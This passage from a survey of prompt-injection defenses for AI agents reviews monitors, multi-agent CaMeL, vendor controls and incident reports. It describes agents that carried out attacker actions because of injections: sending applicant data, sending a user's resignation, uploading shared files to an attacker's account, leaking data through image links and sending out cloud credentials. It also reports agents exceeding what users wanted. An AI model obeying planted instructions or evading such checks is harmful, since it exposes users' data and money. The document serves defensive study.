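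Chinaei's remedy, a monitor called ARM, records each refusal as an event that may influence the agent's next action. It links the refusal to the next tool call and can block that call if it would send data out. The link is a deliberately cautious guess, because nobody can see whether the refusal influenced the model. ARM will therefore block some harmless calls that follow a refusal, and it could miss an influence that appears later. It stopped the attacks in all three test scenarios, including one of this kind, while a simpler tracker stopped none. Three scenarios can show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

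A monitor can also give less detail when it refuses. Progent gives the reason for each refusal, which reveals more to a hijacked agent about what the monitor protects. But omitting explanations would probably reduce utility, since refusal messages helped SecureClaw's agent complete more tasks.

### Agents that instruct other agents

In some systems, one agent coordinates several specialized ones. To pay the plumber, a coordinator might ask a mail agent for the invoice and then tell a payment agent what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. The coordinator correctly treats the mail agent's answer as untrusted data, but it may then include that answer in its instructions to the payment agent. The payment agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner reads any attacker's text in the answer as a trusted request.

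The paper demonstrates this with three agents built on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent followed their normal plans, but the messaging agent received the planted text as part of its instructions and added the email to its plan.

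The paper proves that the same weakness exists in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if users can ask for one tool's result to be passed to another.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, has agents communicate over two separate channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner never sees. The data keeps its labels, so a policy can still apply after the data reaches another agent.

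The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2%, or about nine attacks, when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. In each of those nine or so attacks, untrusted text had passed from one agent to another as an instruction. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded. The attacks were fixed, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defense.

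Most of the loss of utility comes from CaMeL itself. On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 points and 0.85 points. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results.

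The researchers tested all these systems with no security policies, so the results cover only attacks that change which tools the agents call. Multi-CaMeL's data channel would carry an altered account number as designed. The payment agent would need a policy to stop it, and the operator would have to choose, as with a single agent, whether to block the payment, ask the user or accept the risk.

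## Evidence from products and incidents

Companies that sell agents combine both families of defense. The out-of-band controls they turn on by default mostly limit which websites, folders or networks an agent can reach. Controls that check where a tool call's arguments came from are still experimental. In most failures these companies have disclosed, the attack used a route that the existing rules allowed or didn't cover.

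### OpenAI: training, then fewer connections

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with an agent mode in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could steer the agent, as Fortune (2025) reported. That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

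The article mainly announced an in-band defense. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that tests injections in a simulator and revises them after reading the agent's private reasoning. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that work, then has the attacker search for new ones against the updated agent. RETA's attacker practiced only against an undefended copy. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update.

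OpenAI's next major control works outside the model. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for people, such as executives, who face unusually serious threats. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also limits or turns off agent mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. An injection can't reverse these restrictions, but they would probably also prevent the assistant from paying the plumber unless an administrator had allowed an app for it. OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts in June 2026 but considers it unnecessary for most users.

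OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives the reasoning behind such limits. The most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so a filter has to recognize a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, looked like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring and worked in 50% of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI therefore wants to limit what a deceived agent can do, much as a company caps the refunds that a customer service worker can give.

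One such limit, Safe Url, checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows about fail before this check because the trained model refuses. That would mean in-band training stops more attacks than Safe Url does, but OpenAI gives no counts and can't include attacks it never noticed. OpenAI also says its link protection covers only leaks through web addresses and doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

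### Google: a critic that doesn't read the page

An agent in Chrome may work in a browser that is already logged in to its user's bank. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's browser security team planned to protect such an agent. The in-band defenses include a main model that is trained against known attacks and uses spotlighting, and a classifier that checks each page for injections.

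A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each proposed action. It receives the user's goal and a description of the action, but no unfiltered web content. Parker names CaMeL as a partial inspiration, but unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's main model reads the page before choosing an action. The critic is closer to Claude Code's action classifier, and both have difficulty telling whether an account number is the right one.

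Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. Parker's design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A model judges which sites are relevant to the task without seeing the pages, and the browser enforces its choices. This should stop a hijacked agent from taking data out of an unrelated account. At first, Google implemented only the second list. In August, Berschadski (2026) confirmed in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome's design limits agents to relevant sites, but did not mention separate lists.

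Some of Chrome's checks are deterministic. Web addresses that the model writes must match known public ones, so the agent can't hide private data in an invented address. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks. The check before a payment was less certain, because Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause". Berschadski describes human approval as a requirement for financial transactions.

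The business version of Chrome also applies an employee's access limits to their agent. This keeps the agent out of files the employee can't open, but an injection could still make the agent misuse the employee's authority to pay suppliers. Google measures attack success when it changes these defenses, but neither article gives the figures.

### Microsoft: labels behind a switch

Microsoft (2025) separates defenses that only make an attack less likely from those that guarantee a particular attack will fail. It prefers the second kind but uses both, because it regards reliable detection of injections as an unsolved problem. Its products combine spotlighting and a classifier with access controls, blocks on known ways of leaking data, and user consent. In Outlook, for example, the assistant can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

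In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES's information-flow labels to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads bug reports on GitHub. A planted instruction tells it to read a file of secrets and post the contents publicly. FIDES lets the agent read the file, then blocks the post because the agent's context now contains private data. The developer can turn such a block into an approval request, and whoever answers it then decides whether the secrets are posted.

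The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should stop treating unlabeled tools as trusted by default. It also calls the approval requests coarse, because they don't show the user all the relevant labels.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar prototype in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The prototype is also off by default and covers only selected tools from GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The server labels content from public code repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but the server would label an outsider's bug report as trusted if someone copied it into a private repository.

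### Anthropic: different boundaries for different users

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains why the company's products have different boundaries. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, and many developers can judge whether a command is safe. Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to understand shell commands. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared.

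Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent loop inside a virtual machine. Any startup failure in the machine made the product unusable, so the company moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security small because the machine still controls which files and network connections that code can use.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced an optional sandbox for Claude Code that the operating system enforces. Commands can change files only in the project folder and can connect only to approved servers. The article argues that each restriction depends on the other. With open network access, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read, and with open file access, it could tamper with the system and escape the network restriction.

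In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode's classifier now makes many of the decisions that users used to make. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Under the earlier definitions, the main controls fall into these families:

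| Control | Family | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Out-of-band, coarse | Optional; available to personal accounts since June |
| Chrome's alignment critic | Hybrid | In use as of August |
| Chrome's limits on websites | Hybrid: a model judges relevance, the browser enforces the limit | In use as of August |
| FIDES in Agent Framework | Out-of-band | Experimental and optional as of May |
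| Claude Code's sandbox | Out-of-band, coarse | Launched as an option in October 2025 |
| Claude Cowork's virtual machine | Out-of-band, coarse | Standard for running code |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Hybrid | Default on most individual and team plans since August |

### A leak through an approved domain

Outside researchers found that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork give away a user's documents. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the shared folder and uploaded them to that account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork must reach to work.

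Neither the model nor the network filter stopped this attack, although the filter applied its rule correctly. The virtual machine still limited the damage, because the code could access only what the user had shared. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving every function an agent can reach through it. It added a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials, so the attacker's key no longer works.

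Singh and Srinivasa created the same gap in their experiments when their guard approved an upload based on its destination. Many services that an agent legitimately needs can also store data for strangers. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

### Other failures

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a data leak to Microsoft. The model could include an image link in its answer, and the user's browser would send data to an attacker when it loaded the image. Microsoft blocked this route with a deterministic rule and took similar steps against other routes, such as certain untrusted links. The rule works even if the model follows the injected instructions. However, Microsoft wrote it after someone had found the leak, and an attacker can look for a route that nobody has reported.

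In another demonstration, researchers attacked coding assistants connected to GitHub's MCP server. An outsider posted a request in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent with access to both could copy the private information into a public comment. Ordinary permissions didn't prevent this because each step used access that the agent's user had. Microsoft argues that labels would have blocked the comment while still letting the agent work without interruption when it used only public or only private repositories. This follows from the policy Microsoft describes, but it isn't a record of labels stopping a real attack.

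Checks also fail if they start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project act before the user had decided whether to trust its folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command that an attacker had put there, so the attacker didn't need to deceive a model. The flaws violated complete mediation, and Anthropic fixed them by having Claude Code read the settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

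In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine setup work but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. The attack falls outside the standard threat model because the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, so defenses that compare an action with that request could not detect it. Anthropic argues that only limits on files and network connections can stop this kind of attack, though the repeats don't measure how well such limits work.

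### Why the public record is incomplete

These cases show what attackers can do, but not how often they do it. Most came from researchers looking for flaws, and rewards influence where they look. Google, for example, pays up to $20,000 for a serious breach of Chrome's agent boundaries. Companies can also choose which reports to describe. Anthropic appears most often here, which may reflect its openness more than the quality of its products. Willison (2026) praised its account and complained that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly.

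A successful attack can be hard to find afterward. Anthropic notes that when an injection makes an agent send out data, the log may show only an authorized request. Isolation can make this worse. Cowork's virtual machine prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside it, and exported logs let administrators review events only after they happen.

The public hears even less about attacks that fail. Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. But all three were mistakes by its own agents, so they aren't evidence of how auto mode handles an attacker.

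### How people answer permission prompts

Most of the public data on human approval comes from Anthropic. In a May 2026 article, it reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic estimates that the prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they look more closely at a plan than at the commands that follow.

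Anthropic's study of paid testers gives more direct evidence. The share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, it blocked 89% of them. The published totals also show how far the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
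|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the human reviewer and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A tired human reviewer therefore adds very little. Someone who sees only a few difficult cases might do better, but the study didn't test this.

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison weren't injections designed to deceive a reviewer, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side would have blocked. In its account of how auto mode works, Anthropic reported an earlier test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly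 be from 8% to 30%.

Data from real use also favors auto mode, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. An outside test that Anthropic commissioned is no more informative about the classifier, because only 0.09% of injections succeeded even with permission checks turned off, compared with none in auto mode.

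Many users avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Watching the agent this way can catch a visible mistake, but a transfer triggered by an injection may finish before anyone reacts.

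In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should help people pay attention, but even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands. The sandbox probably helps more by blocking some actions without asking anyone.

Companies still ask users to approve actions when no fixed rule can decide whether to allow them. Microsoft calls this approval the last line of defense, and Chrome and ChatGPT use it for purchases. These approval prompts are rarer than a coding agent's and often involve money, so people may read them more carefully, but the companies' descriptions include no measurements of this. Microsoft's prototypes can show where untrusted data came from, so a prompt about the altered invoice could warn that the account number came from an email.
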